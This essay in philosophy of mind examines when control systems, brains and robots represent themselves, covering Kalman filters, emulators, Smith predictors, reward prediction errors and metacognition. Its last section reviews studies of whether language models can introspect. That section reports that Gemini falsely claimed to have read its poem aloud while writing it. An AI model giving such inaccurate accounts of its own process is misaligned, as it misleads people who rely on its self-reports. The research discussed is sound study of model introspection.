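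The one-variable filter shows why the variance levels off. If P starts at zero and Q and R stay at 2 and 4, the gain rises from 0.33 to 0.45 and 0.49 over the first three steps, and the variance from 1.3 to 1.8 and 1.95. They settle at 0.5 and 2. (That the participants' variance also settled near 2 is a coincidence.)

Wolpert and colleagues made their filter overestimate the effect of force on the arm because people overestimate how far they have moved, so the filter's prediction of an overestimate doesn't support the model. The filter also reproduced the timing of the errors, which is better evidence. The experiment supports the view that the brain combines commands and sensations in roughly this way, but it doesn't show what kind of structure makes the predictions. Grush points out that the structure could be a lookup table, a large memory of past commands and what followed them, or it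 could have a separate part for each important variable, such as the angle of the elbow, with the parts affecting one another as those variables do.

### Grush's emulation theory

Grush calls a forward model an emulator, and thinks the brain also uses its emulators when the body is at rest. To produce an imagined movement, the brain would have to stop its commands from reaching the muscles and set the gain to zero, so that real sensations no longer corrected the emulator. The commands would still drive the emulator, which would produce mock sensations of the movement.

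Brain scans show that many areas involved in movement are active when people imagine moving. Imagined actions also take about as long as real ones. Both findings also fit a rival account, on which imagery is just activity in the motor areas, with no emulator. Grush replies that a motor plan does not have the same form as a sensation. He compares the rival account to a pilot who moves her hands and feet without a flight simulator, so that nothing turns her movements into instrument readings.

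Grush also argues from phantom limbs. Some people who have lost an arm feel that they can move the missing arm, while others feel that it is paralysed. Those who feel paralysis commonly had a paralysed arm before the amputation. Grush suggests that their emulators learned during that time that no command moved the arm, and still predict this. These people know what movement they want to make, so they seem to lack the emulator's response to the plan. The explanation is attractive, but the pattern has exceptions, and Grush's source for it was a personal communication from the neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran.

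This capacity to run while disconnected is Grush's test for representation. In 1997, he distinguished presentations, which carry information about something while connected to it, from representations, which a system uses off-line to try out actions without suffering their consequences. One of his examples is a chess player who tries out moves on a second board.

Watt's governor fails the test because its arms drop and hang still if a mechanic disconnects the spindle from the engine. A separate motor could spin them, but they would then show only how far the valve would open at that speed, not how the engine would respond. Clark makes much the same point against van Gelder. The engine's speed drives the arms continuously, whereas people posited internal representations largely to explain how we deal with things that are distant, merely possible or non-existent, as when we plan next year's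 holiday. Clark accepts a state that carries information and controls behaviour as a weak stand-in, but a strong one must be able to guide behaviour when its object is absent.

In the UC San Diego lecture slides *Representation*, Bechtel defends his more liberal view. He accepts that it makes representations nearly ubiquitous, and answers that this is how neuroscientists use the word. He also asks what connects an off-line emulator with its target, since nothing links them at the time, and suggests that presentations might be the building blocks of representations. This seems right about emulators. Part of an emulator is about the elbow, even during imagined movements, because it follows the elbow during real ones and the senses correct its errors. But if so, it is odd to say that this part represents the elbow only when it has stopped following it.

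A forward model that always runs just ahead of a real movement and never off-line poses another difficulty. The University of Edinburgh's *Computational Thinkers*, slides based on work by Clark and Grush, allows that such a model might count as a representation, but asks for a reason to say that it stands in for something rather than just carrying information about it. One reason is that for the first fraction of a second after a command, the model is used in place of feedback that doesn't exist yet. The governor's arms never do this, because they move only after the speed has changed. Off-line use may therefore be good evidence that something is a representation without being what makes it one.

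### Four conditions for structural representation

Some philosophers think the controversy about simple detectors shows that covariation was the wrong place to start. As Artiga (2026) explains, critics accuse theories of representation of being so liberal that they make the idea trivial, and defenders have turned to structural representations, which work like maps or models, as a stricter standard. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, proposes four conditions that together are enough for a mechanism to contain a representation:

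- Structural correspondence: relations among the parts of one structure match relations among the parts of another, at least roughly.
- Guidance of action: some other component uses the structure to act, and can do its job properly only if the correspondence holds.
- Decoupled use: the structure can guide action while the thing it stands for is absent or not driving it.
- Error the system can detect: the mechanism has some way of registering that the structure is wrong.

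His main example is a toy car that must drive along an S-shaped track. The car contains an S-shaped groove, and a rudder that moves along it turns the steering wheel. The groove corresponds to the track and guides the car. If somebody replaces it with a groove of another shape, the car crashes.

The first two conditions alone would admit too much, since a key opens a lock only if their shapes match, and nobody thinks the key represents the lock. Gładziejewski therefore adds a third condition, decoupled use, which has a weak and a strong form. The groove meets the weak form because the track acts on neither the groove nor the steering wheel, although the car must be on the track for the groove to be useful. A car that met the strong form would contain a miniature of itself and of the track, and would test different grooves in miniature before it set off. To meet the last condition, the car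 could count how often it bumped into the sides, or compare its distance from them with the distance recorded in the miniature. The detector only has to respond to the error, for instance by stopping the car and starting another round of tests, and needn't represent it.

This account also solves the problem that made Ruffini's shared information fail as a test for models. Correspondence is symmetric, and everything corresponds to itself, but depending on a correspondence has neither property. The groove has to match the track to do its job, while the track has no job that depends on matching the groove. *Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) makes the idea testable. An experimenter should be able to improve or spoil a system's performance by changing how closely its internal structure matches the target, within limits, since a map that showed everything would be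 too cumbersome to use. The paper's example is the rat's hippocampus, where the pattern of certain cells firing together mirrors the distances between places.

The philosopher Marco Facchin objects that ordinary detectors can meet the conditions too. A thermostat's strip bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of the bends matches the order of the temperatures, and the thermostat works only because of this match. Facchin argues that, with a few additions, some detectors also allow decoupled use and error detection. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer a related argument by saying that detectors merely react, while a structural representation lets a system partly control its behaviour from within. This distinguishes a thermostat from a rat planning a route, but many industrial controllers also partly control their behaviour from within, as the rat does.

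### The Smith predictor

In 1957, the American engineer Otto Smith published a design for controlling processes with long delays. Suppose a factory heats water from 10 °C and sends it through a pipe to a tank. Each unit of heat warms the water by one degree, and the water takes five minutes to reach a thermometer at the far end of the pipe. Every minute, the controller measures the difference between the wanted temperature and the reading, and changes the heat by half that amount.

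The water is steady at 35 °C when someone raises the target temperature to 40 °C. For five minutes the thermometer still reads 35 °C, so the controller raises the heat by 2.5 units every minute. By the time the first warmer water reaches the thermometer, the heater is warming water to 47.5 °C. The controller then cuts the heat for too long, and the temperature swings up and down.

A Smith predictor contains a model of the heater and a list of its last five predictions, one for each minute's worth of water in the pipe. It replaces the thermometer's reading with

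predicted temperature at the heater + (thermometer reading − predicted reading)

After the first change, the predicted temperature at the heater is 37.5. The thermometer reads 35, which matches the expected value in the list, so the controller receives 37.5 + (35 − 35) and adds only 1.25 more units. After five minutes the water leaving the heater is at 39.8 °C.

The difference in brackets corrects for changes the model doesn't predict. If the incoming water cools to 8 °C after the temperature has settled at 40, the thermometer reading will fall to 38 while the model still predicts 40. The controller receives 38 and adds heat until the reading returns to 40. The model then predicts 42 and stays two degrees too high.

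Slides from the University of Edinburgh mention evidence that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, works as a Smith predictor, and note that damage to it makes people's reaching movements oscillate. The water controller also oscillates without its model.

The Smith predictor clearly meets the first two of Gładziejewski's conditions. The order of the predictions in the list matches the order of the water in the pipe, and the controller depends on this match. If the pump slows and the water takes eight minutes to arrive, the list is three entries too short. The predicted reading then rises before the real one does, and the controller adds unnecessary heat.

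An ordinary Smith predictor's use of its model is only partly decoupled. The water never acts on the model, which gets its input from the commands. If the thermometer fails, the model alone can guide the heating for a while. But the predictor can't try out a command without sending it to the heater. An engineer could copy the model onto a laptop and experiment with it there, but then the engineer, not the controller, would be using it.

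The predictor also only half meets the condition about error. It compares its prediction with the reading, as Gładziejewski's more advanced toy car does, but then adds the difference to the feedback and keeps the same model, so nothing in it responds to the difference as a sign that the model is wrong.

### A controller that revises its own model

A self-tuning controller uses such differences to re-estimate the numbers in its model. Suppose limescale builds up on the heater, so that each unit of heat now warms the water by only 0.8 degrees. The incoming water is at 10 °C again, and the controller supplies 30 units, which its model predicts will bring the water to 40 °C. Five minutes later the thermometer reads 34 °C. The water has warmed by 24 degrees, or 0.8 for each unit, so the controller lowers its stored figure from 1 to 0.9, halfway to 0.8. On the next two rounds the figure falls to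 0.85 and then 0.825. As it approaches 0.8, the heat supplied approaches the 37.5 units needed to bring the water to 40 °C.

Grush thinks emulators in the brain must do something similar, because limbs grow and muscles weaken. He calls such changes plant drift.

The self-tuning controller meets the condition about error, since it responds to a bad prediction by changing the model. It can still attribute the error to the wrong cause, as an echo canceller can when somebody talks near the microphone. A reading of 34 °C could result from a weak heater or from incoming water at 4 °C. Raising the heat to 40 units would distinguish the two, because a weak heater would give 42 °C and cold water 44 °C, but holding a temperature steady does not call for that change.

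An engineer can achieve strong decoupled use by adding a planner. In model predictive control, which is common in oil refineries and chemical plants, the controller simulates many possible sequences of commands, chooses the one with the best predicted result, sends the first command in that sequence, and then repeats the process. Most of the futures it simulates never happen. The controller could even plan how to start the plant before anybody switched the plant on.

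| Condition | Governor | Smith predictor | Self-tuning controller with a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural correspondence | Weak: wider angles go with higher speeds | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance of action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decoupled use | No | Weak form only | Yes |
| Error the system can detect | No | Compares, but never revises its model | Yes |

So an industrial controller can meet all four conditions. This needn't count against Gładziejewski's account, because he set out to say what makes an explanation representational, not to find a mark of the mental. His conditions distinguish the governor from machines with a much better claim to contain representations, and an engineer can check whether a machine meets them.

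### Whose states the model is about

The factory's controller represents a heater, some water and a pipe. None of these is part of the controller, so it doesn't represent itself, however good its model is. If we count the whole factory as the system, the factory represents one of its own states, in the same weak sense as the heated house did.

A forward model of an arm is different because the arm and the model belong to the same animal, which is enough for the animal to represent itself. The boundary around an animal is also less arbitrary than the one around a factory, because brain and arm grow together, share a blood supply and die together. Someone who holds that people represent themselves but thermostats don't could reasonably cite this difference.

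But the estimator works the same way whether or not what it tracks belongs to the animal. A surgeon who operates through a robotic arm has to predict how that arm will move, and the same equations would work. If the robotic arm responds to commands in the same way as the surgeon's own arm, nothing in the forward model marks either one as the surgeon's, just as nothing in the fly's efference copy marks a turn as the fly's.

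The Kalman filter contains another possible self-representation, unrelated to bodies. The estimate of 11 is about the hand, but the variance of 2 seems to be about the estimate, because it indicates how far off the estimate is likely to be. The filter uses this variance to set its gain, and the variance can be wrong. If the sensor's noise has a variance of 12 but the filter uses 4, the true variance of the estimate is 4 rather than 2. On this reading, a filter with a few lines of code would have a metarepresentation.

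Another interpretation is that both numbers describe the hand, and together they mean that it is probably within a centimetre or two of 11. This interpretation fits the simple filter better, because the filter's variance doesn't change with the estimate's accuracy. If the sensor had read 30 instead of 12, the filter would have moved its estimate to 20 and still given it a variance of 2. Some adaptive filters track the size of their errors and revise their variances to match. These filters are only slightly more complicated, but it is harder to deny that they monitor their own estimates.

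### Robots that learn the shape of their own bodies

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that inferred the structure of its own body. Its program had information about the robot's parts but not about how they were connected. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. The program then built several models of bodies that would have tilted that way, and searched for the movement for which the models predicted the most different tilts. The robot made that movement, the program discarded or altered the models that had predicted the result badly, and the cycle repeated. Once it had a good model, the program tested ways of walking in simulation and used the best one. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot's sensor readings no longer matched the model's predictions, so the program revised the model and found a different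 way to walk.

Gładziejewski cites this robot as a real machine somewhat like his car with a miniature of itself, and the robot meets all four conditions. In 2025, Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson reported in *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves* that a robot could learn a model of its shape and movement from a short video of itself. The robot used the model to plan movements, detect damage and recover from it.

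The robots do two things that the self-tuning controller can't. First, the 2006 robot can revise which parts its model contains and how they join. Limescale only changed the correct value of a number that an engineer had already put in the controller's model. If somebody had moved the heater to the other end of the pipe, no value of that number would have been right. Second, the robot chooses some of its movements to learn about its body, whereas the controller never raised the heat just to test whether the heater was weak.

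These are large improvements in what a machine can learn, but the machine is still modelling a plant. The plant is the robot's body only because the researchers connected the program to that body. Like the forward model of an arm, the robot's model doesn't have to represent the body as the robot's own.

A body model also doesn't meet the requirements of theories such as Kriegel's, because it represents a body rather than a mental state. The 2006 robot's model covered its legs and joints but not the program that chose between models. In that respect, an adaptive filter that revises its confidence in its own estimates comes closer to meeting these requirements than a robot that has learned the whole shape of its body.

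## Reward prediction errors

An adaptive filter changes a stored number when its predictions are wrong. Animals seem to learn what their actions are worth in much the same way. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how machines can learn from rewards, offers a simple account of how this could work. Many of its algorithms use the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a learner receives and the reward it expected.

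Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for juice. Its brain stores an estimate V of how much juice a press will bring on average, where 1 is a full drop. V is 0.6, and this time the rat gets a full drop. The error is

δ = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

The learner then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, this gives

new V = 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.64

If no juice had come, the error would have been −0.6 and the new estimate 0.54. The learning rate is low because a single reward may not be typical. If the lever delivers a full drop on six presses in ten and nothing on the others, an estimate of 0.6 is right. Every press still produces an error, but six increases of 0.04 in the estimate cancel four decreases of 0.06.

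### Dopamine neurons

Often an animal can tell that a reward is coming before it arrives. Temporal-difference learning allows for this by treating a rise in expectation as if it were itself a reward. de Font Reaulx gives the error in this form:

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

Here s is the learner's situation at one moment and s′ its situation at the next, V is the reward it expects from each, and r is any reward it receives in between. Suppose a light always comes on one second before a full drop of juice, and nothing predicts the light. When the light comes on, there is no juice yet, but the expected reward jumps from 0 to 1, so the error is [0 + 1] − 0, or 1. When the juice arrives, the error is [1 + 0] − 1, or 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is [0 + 0] − 1, or −1.

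In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found this pattern in dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. These neurons fire at a steady background rate, and they fired faster when juice came without warning. Once a monkey had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, they fired faster at the light or sound and did not respond to the juice. When the expected juice did not come, they fired more slowly at the moment it was due. If the neurons simply signalled reward, they should have responded to the juice even when the monkey expected it.

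Neuroscientists still widely accept that midbrain dopamine neurons carry prediction errors, but many doubt that they all carry the same one. The Transmitter reports that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues have proposed a model in which each neuron responds to its own narrow selection of cues, which would explain why recordings from different neurons vary so much. Experiments on rats and people suggest that dopamine also helps them learn features of a reward unrelated to its value.

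### Shea's argument that the error is a metarepresentation

Nicholas Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that the dopamine signal represents another representation. He counts a signal as a metarepresentation only if its correctness depends on the content of another representation. The remark that a road sign gives too short a distance passes this fairly strict test, but the remark that the sign is rusty doesn't, because it isn't about what the sign represents. A signal can pass without having concepts such as "belief" or "prediction".

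On Shea's account, the reward prediction error indicates that the stored estimate "differs from the current feedback, and by how much", and also instructs the brain to revise the estimate up or down in proportion. In the rat's case, the signal of 0.4 indicates that the estimate is 0.4 below the juice that has just arrived, and raises the estimate.

Shea's wording compares the estimate with the latest reward, which is more careful than saying that the estimate is too low. If the lever delivers a drop on six presses in ten, an estimate of 0.6 is not too low, even when a full drop arrives. But it is 0.4 below that reward, so the signal is correct on Shea's wording. Following the instruction to raise the estimate then makes it slightly less accurate, and later errors correct it.

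Shea's test determines which contents count as metarepresentational, but not which mechanisms have such contents. For that he relies on the signal's role in learning, which he treats as evidence. He proposes no arrangement of parts that would be sufficient for having such contents, and he says that his conclusion does not extend to every comparator circuit, meaning any circuit that subtracts one signal from another. A thermostat can contain such a circuit too, which raises the question of how it differs from a system that learns from reward prediction errors.

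### Prediction error and control error

Take an electronic thermostat set to 20 °C in a room at 18.

| | Thermostat | Reward learner |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 20 − 18 = 2 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Stored quantity | Wanted temperature | Expected reward |
| What the error changes | The room | The stored expectation |
| What the error leaves alone | The set point | The world |
| Can the stored quantity be inaccurate? | No | Yes |

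A thermostat's set point of 20 degrees is not inaccurate when the room is at 18, just as a shopping list is not inaccurate when the cupboard is empty. So the thermostat's error can't indicate that the set point is wrong about the room. The error's only effect is to heat the room, which makes sense if the error simply indicates that the room is too cold. One could still argue that the set point represents a goal and the error represents that goal as unmet by two degrees, but the heating can be explained without this. A positive reward prediction error, by contrast, raises an estimate of reward, which makes sense only if something is wrong with the estimate.

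An error can revise a stored representation without being a metarepresentation. The integral controller's error revises a stored total that probably represents how much heat the room needs, but the error doesn't measure how far that total is from the correct value. Just after somebody opens the window, the total is five units too low, but the error is zero because the room has not cooled yet.

The reward learner compares its estimate with the reward and uses the difference to revise the estimate. The thermostat only compares its set point with the temperature, and the integral controller only revises its total. Perhaps doing both is enough for metarepresentation.

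A simple adaptive filter does both. Suppose a speakerphone stores a single number, 0.6, as its estimate of how strongly the sound from its loudspeaker returns to its microphone. A common rule for revising such an estimate is

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × error × loudspeaker signal

If the loudspeaker emits 1 unit, the phone predicts an echo of 0.6. If the microphone picks up 1, the error is 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.64. When the loudspeaker signal is 1, the phone's update rule is the same as the rat's.

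Someone who thinks the rat's signal is a metarepresentation therefore has to accept that the phone's is too, or find a difference that is not in the arithmetic. The rat's signal got its function from evolution and the phone's from an engineer. The rat's estimate also helps the rat choose what to do. Shea can appeal to differences like these, because he never claimed that the arithmetic was sufficient, but he would have to explain why they matter to what the signal is about. It seems more reasonable to accept that the phone's signal is a metarepresentation, since the phone's stored number can be wrong about the room and one job of the error signal is to correct that number.

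The phone also sends this error signal down the line, as the voice of whoever is speaking near it. If the stored estimate is already correct, the same signal falsely indicates an error in it to the part of the phone that revises it. Information alone could not determine what the thermostat's lamp represented, and the subtraction can't determine what the error signal represents, because the same subtraction produces the signal for both uses.

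### Could the signal be about the world alone?

A critic could accept all this and still say that the rat's signal means only that the juice was better than usual, which is a fact about the juice, not the rat.

While the rat is still learning, the signal can be true on one interpretation and false on the other. Suppose presses of a different lever bring 0.9 of a drop on average, the rat's estimate is 0.6, and this press brings 0.8, so the error is 0.2. The signal is false if it means "better than usual", as the critic holds, because 0.8 is below this lever's average, but true if it means that the estimate is 0.2 below the latest reward. It moves the estimate in the right direction, to 0.62, so learning would depend on false signals if the critic were right. This favours Shea's interpretation.

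In a better version of the critic's argument, the signal could mean "0.2 more". The estimate would fix what the reward is more than, just as a speaker's location fixes where it is raining when they say "It's raining", so the signal would depend on the estimate without being about it. The instruction to revise is harder to explain this way, because it must be an instruction to revise something. But the critic can reply that the wiring determines what changes, so the signal need only convey "up a little". Neither side has a decisive argument, and the choice depends on whether one thinks a signal's content should include everything that explains its effect.

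In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Figdor rejects Shea's conclusion for a different reason. She thinks prediction errors are evaluations, not representations, and that the two differ in function and in the standards that apply to them. An error of 0.4 could come from a reward of 1 when the rat expected 0.6, or from a reward of 0.5 when it expected 0.1, so the error alone doesn't specify how things are in the world, as people usually want a representation to do. Figdor does not deny that evaluations are about things, but she argues that philosophers have been wrong to assume that all aboutness is representation. If an evaluation can be about a stored estimate, she drops the word "representation" but keeps most of what Shea wanted. It also seems natural to call the signal inaccurate if noise in a neuron turns 0.4 into 0.7.

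### Monitoring without metarepresentation

A longer dispute concerns signals that seem to indicate to an animal how well it is thinking. In one experiment, Adam Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to identify the stronger of two smells in a mixture. The reward for a correct choice came several seconds later, and a rat could give up waiting and start again. The rats tended to give up when their choice was likely to be wrong. Rats sometimes chose correctly and sometimes incorrectly for the same mixture, so the smell alone could not explain how long they waited. The activity of some neurons at the front of the brain varied with the accuracy of the choice rather than the expected reward.

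Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, takes such results to show that animals monitor their own thinking without representing it, which she calls procedural metacognition. Its cues include how long an answer takes to come and how many alternatives come with it. A student who is slow to remember the capital of Australia may feel doubtful because of the delay, and so check an atlas. This process doesn't have to represent what the memory is about. For Proust, these feelings are not metarepresentations, because a metarepresentation refers to the content of another representation and requires concepts, including a concept of oneself.

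Carruthers agrees with that conclusion but thinks the feelings don't monitor thinking at all. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, explain the animals' behaviour as the result of estimating risk. A rat that gives up waiting would be responding to the chance of getting no reward, which is a fact about the world. That chance depends partly on how clearly the rat smelled the mixture, but an estimate can depend on the state of one's senses without being about them. Langland-Hassan, in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, describes a similar challenge from the psychologist Josef Perner. An animal that avoids a hard test may have judged only that the test is difficult. That judgement depends on the animal's abilities, just as a person's judgement that a room is hot depends on the person but isn't about that person's mind.

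Either account could be right about feelings of uncertainty but wrong about reward prediction errors. On Carruthers's reading, the error would concern only the juice, but this has trouble explaining the rat that is still learning. On Proust's reading, the error would respond to how the brain stores or processes the estimate, rather than to the estimate's content. But the error is 0.4 because the stored value is 0.6, whatever the brain uses to store it. Langland-Hassan makes much the same objection to Proust's own model of confidence. The model describes a computation that many materials could carry out, so its later stages must respond to the values that the earlier stages compute, not to the neurons that hold them.

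The two kinds of signal may also be related. Proust describes research on confidence prediction errors, which are differences between an animal's present confidence and a running average based on how earlier confident choices turned out. They seem to involve some of the same parts of the brain as reward prediction errors. An animal could use them to learn how far to trust its memory, even without a reward. If Shea is right about reward, these errors would seem to be metarepresentations too, even if the feelings they help to produce are not.

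### Fly-swatting and jump-roping

Carruthers also objects that Proust's approach makes metacognition trivial. If predicting and correcting one's own processing is enough for metacognition, the system that controls the muscles has it, because that system uses forward models. Langland-Hassan raises the same worry about Shea's approach. If representing the content of one's own states without concepts is enough, "fly-swatting and jump-roping become metacognitive events".

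Proust replies that using a forward model isn't enough for metacognition. She defines metacognition as a capacity of the whole animal that serves activities aimed at information, such as remembering, and works through conscious feelings the animal can act on or ignore. This answers the objection to her own view, but it relies on feelings that are difficult to establish in a rat. It also doesn't limit what counts as metarepresentation. A reward prediction error changes the stored estimate whether or not the rat feels anything, so it isn't metacognition by Proust's definition, but it could still represent another representation.

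In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers recommends studying metarepresentation separately from the deliberate control of thought. That seems sensible here, because each can occur without the other. A student can decide to check an atlas without representing any thought, and the speakerphone may represent its own estimate without deciding anything. If we accept Shea's argument, we must also accept that metarepresentation is common, and perhaps that it occurs in most telephones.

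### Prediction errors throughout the brain

Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, extend Shea's argument from reward to perception and movement. Predictive processing is the theory that the brain consists largely of layered models, each predicting the activity of the layer below. Each layer sends up the part of its input that the prediction missed, and the layer above uses this error to improve its model. In Pain and Mann's example, a person wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner. When they turn on the light, the new input doesn't fit the prediction, and the brain settles on a better explanation, a pile of clothes on a chair.

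Pain and Mann hold that an error signal in this system represents whether a prediction was wrong and by how much. They argue that this content explains why revising the model works, since the revised model makes better predictions when the signal indicates the error correctly. They call predictive processing systems "multi-tasking actor-critic systems", after the kind of reward learner that Shea discusses, and see no special reason to accept metarepresentation in one but not the other.

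They acknowledge that neuroscientists have found reward prediction errors in the brain, whereas the errors in their account exist only if predictive processing is true. They also acknowledge that a simple reward learner stores only an expected reward, while a layer in their system stores a model of how things in the world cause one another. They conclude that the error is about the prediction, not the whole model that produced it.

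One objection is that a metarepresentation can't come before the thing it represents, yet here the errors seem to be what makes the models accurate. Pain and Mann answer that what gives a model its content is different from what keeps it accurate. The model represents the world because its structure resembles the world's, and an animal may be born with a rough model that errors then improve. This is a good answer, and it also applies to the speakerphone. An engineer can give the phone a poor first estimate of the echo, and that estimate is about the echo before any error has corrected it.

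Movement is a bigger problem for the extension. According to predictive processing, a rat presses a lever by predicting the sensations of a pressed lever. The prediction is false at first and produces an error. The brain holds the prediction fixed, and the rat moves until its sensations match. The error changes the world and leaves the stored quantity unchanged, as the thermostat's error does. Pain and Mann accept that an error can lead either to a revised model or to an action, and they could say that it represents the prediction as inaccurate in both cases. But someone could then describe the thermostat as predicting a room at 20 °C, and its error as representing that prediction as two degrees off. To exclude the thermostat, Pain and Mann would need to say that a prediction held fixed to produce movement works as a set point, and that the error it produces is about the rat's position rather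 than about the prediction. The extension would then cover perception and learning but not movement.

### Whose estimate is it?

Suppose a teacher finds an unsigned exam paper and notices that one of the answers is too low. He wrote the answers himself as a schoolboy, but he doesn't recognise the handwriting. He has represented one of his own representations as inaccurate without representing it as his.

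A reward prediction error is like the teacher's judgement in this respect. Shea's argument requires the signal to be about an estimate, and the estimate happens to belong to the same animal. As with the fly's efference copy, nothing in the signal has to indicate whose estimate it is. The signal may not even specify which estimate is wrong, since an error of 0.4 could raise the estimate for the left lever or the right one, depending on which the rat has just pressed. Explicit representation of oneself requires more than this, as the example of the three speakerphones in one room showed.

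Proust similarly distinguishes the feeling that "this is difficult" from the thought "I am really good at that". Langland-Hassan suggests that people might get from a judgement about a task to a thought about themselves by learning a rule that if a question is very difficult, they should believe that they do not know the answer. Following this rule requires a concept of not knowing and some way of thinking of oneself as the one who doesn't know. The reward learner can update its estimate without either. When it replaces 0.6 with 0.64, it keeps no record that the estimate changed.

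## Threshold detectors for a language model's own activations

A rat cannot describe its reward prediction errors, but a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, readily produces sentences about itself. Researchers have begun to test whether any of these sentences depend on what is happening inside the model.

Most large language models are transformers, which turn each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. Dozens of layers then add to these numbers in turn, and the final list determines the probability of each possible next token. Researchers can read or change any of these numbers while the model runs, just as an engineer can inspect and adjust a thermostat, but they understand far less of what they find.

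### Regulation inside a transformer

A transformer regulates its own activations at many points. A step called layer normalisation divides the list of activations by a measure of its overall magnitude (some versions subtract the average first), so that later steps receive lists of similar magnitude. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) reports that some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, called "entropy neurons", use this step. They have almost no direct effect on any token's score, but they increase the list's magnitude, and normalisation then shrinks everything else in it.

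In a toy model, the final list of numbers is 4, 2 and 4. The first two set the scores of the tokens "Paris" and "Lyon", and the third affects no token directly. The length of the list is √(4² + 2² + 4²), or 6. If each score is six times its number divided by the length, the scores are 4 and 2, and the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives "Paris" 88 per cent. If an entropy neuron then raises the third number to 11.1, the length becomes 12 and the scores fall to 2 and 1. "Paris" is still the more likely token, but the model's confidence in it falls to 73 per cent.

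Normalisation has more in common with Watt's governor than with a self-report. When the engine speeds up, the governor's arms rise and close the valve. Similarly, larger numbers in the list produce a larger divisor, which lowers the scores. The model becomes less confident without producing a statement about its confidence. Normalisation is simpler than the governor in one way, because it divides the list once and gets no feedback about the result.

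Someone who accepts Bechtel's account of the governor could still say that the divisor stands in for the size of the list. On that view, a large transformer represents its own states well over a hundred times per token.

### A phone that displays its own temperature

Comșa and Shanahan count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that led to it, a definition they call lightweight. They applied it to two kinds of report from Google's Gemini models.

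When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it, the model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They rejected this account as an imitation of human writers. Their other example was the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among probable tokens. Gemini has no direct access to this setting, and nobody trained the model to detect it. At a low temperature, Gemini observed that its responses had been consistent and focused, and correctly estimated that the temperature was low. The same prompt at a high temperature produced odd grammar and a denial that the model had such a parameter. Comșa and Shanahan accept the successful report as minimal introspection, even though the model worked out its temperature from text it had already written.

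A phone with a sensor on its battery can display "Battery: 38 °C". This message accurately describes an internal state, and the battery's heat causes it to appear. Comșa and Shanahan wrote their definition of introspection for language models, but without that restriction the phone would count as introspecting, and by a more direct route than Gemini's.

They could accept this result, since they say that introspection in their sense need not involve consciousness. If they kept the restriction, they would have to explain why a chatbot's sentence counts and a line on a screen does not. An engineer could make the difference harder to explain by sending the sensor's reading to a chatbot on the phone, which would then correctly tell the owner that it was running hot.

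### An advantage over outside observers

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, use a thermometer example to object to the lightweight definition. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake up. If the person concludes that they have a fever, an internal state has led to an accurate report, but they learned of it the same way anyone else in the room could have. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any process that is available to a third party and needs no more computation.

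They repeated the sampling-temperature test on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), with instructions to make it factual, to make it crazy, or neither. It then judged whether its temperature was high or low. They ran each combination of topic and instruction three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for a total of 567 sentences per model. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature.

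In a second experiment, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences from settings of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. The models judged their own settings no better than a random baseline or than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. Their reports were not reliably accurate, so the models fail the lightweight definition too.

Whether the phone meets the stricter definition depends on what the third party is allowed to do. The display is more reliable than an owner who can only feel the case, but a technician who opens the phone and holds a thermometer to the battery can get an equally reliable reading with no extra computation. Song and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in a footnote. A model with a shortcut to the value of one neuron would have privileged access to it, but intuitively would not be introspecting, so they suggest excluding such low-level states. That might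 exclude the phone too, but on grounds other than a lack of privileged access.

Other experiments have found privileged access. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as predicting, without reasoning first, which word would come at a certain place in their own answer. On average, a model predicted its own behaviour better than other models did. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain why an earlier result of this kind needn't involve self-representation. A model may work out the answer it would give and read the word off that. Another model would work out a slightly different answer, so the first has an advantage from processing the question, without representing itself.

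### Injecting a concept

A model can infer its sampling temperature only from its text, if at all. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instead changed the activations of Anthropic's Claude models directly. To find a pattern for bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. The result is a list of numbers called a concept vector, and adding it to the activations makes the model more likely to talk about bread. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" in this way, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

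A response counted as a success only if the model named the right concept and said that it had noticed something before mentioning the concept. Without the second condition, a model could have written "bread", read the word back and concluded that somebody had injected that concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine models, succeeding on about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was two-thirds of the way through the layers. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

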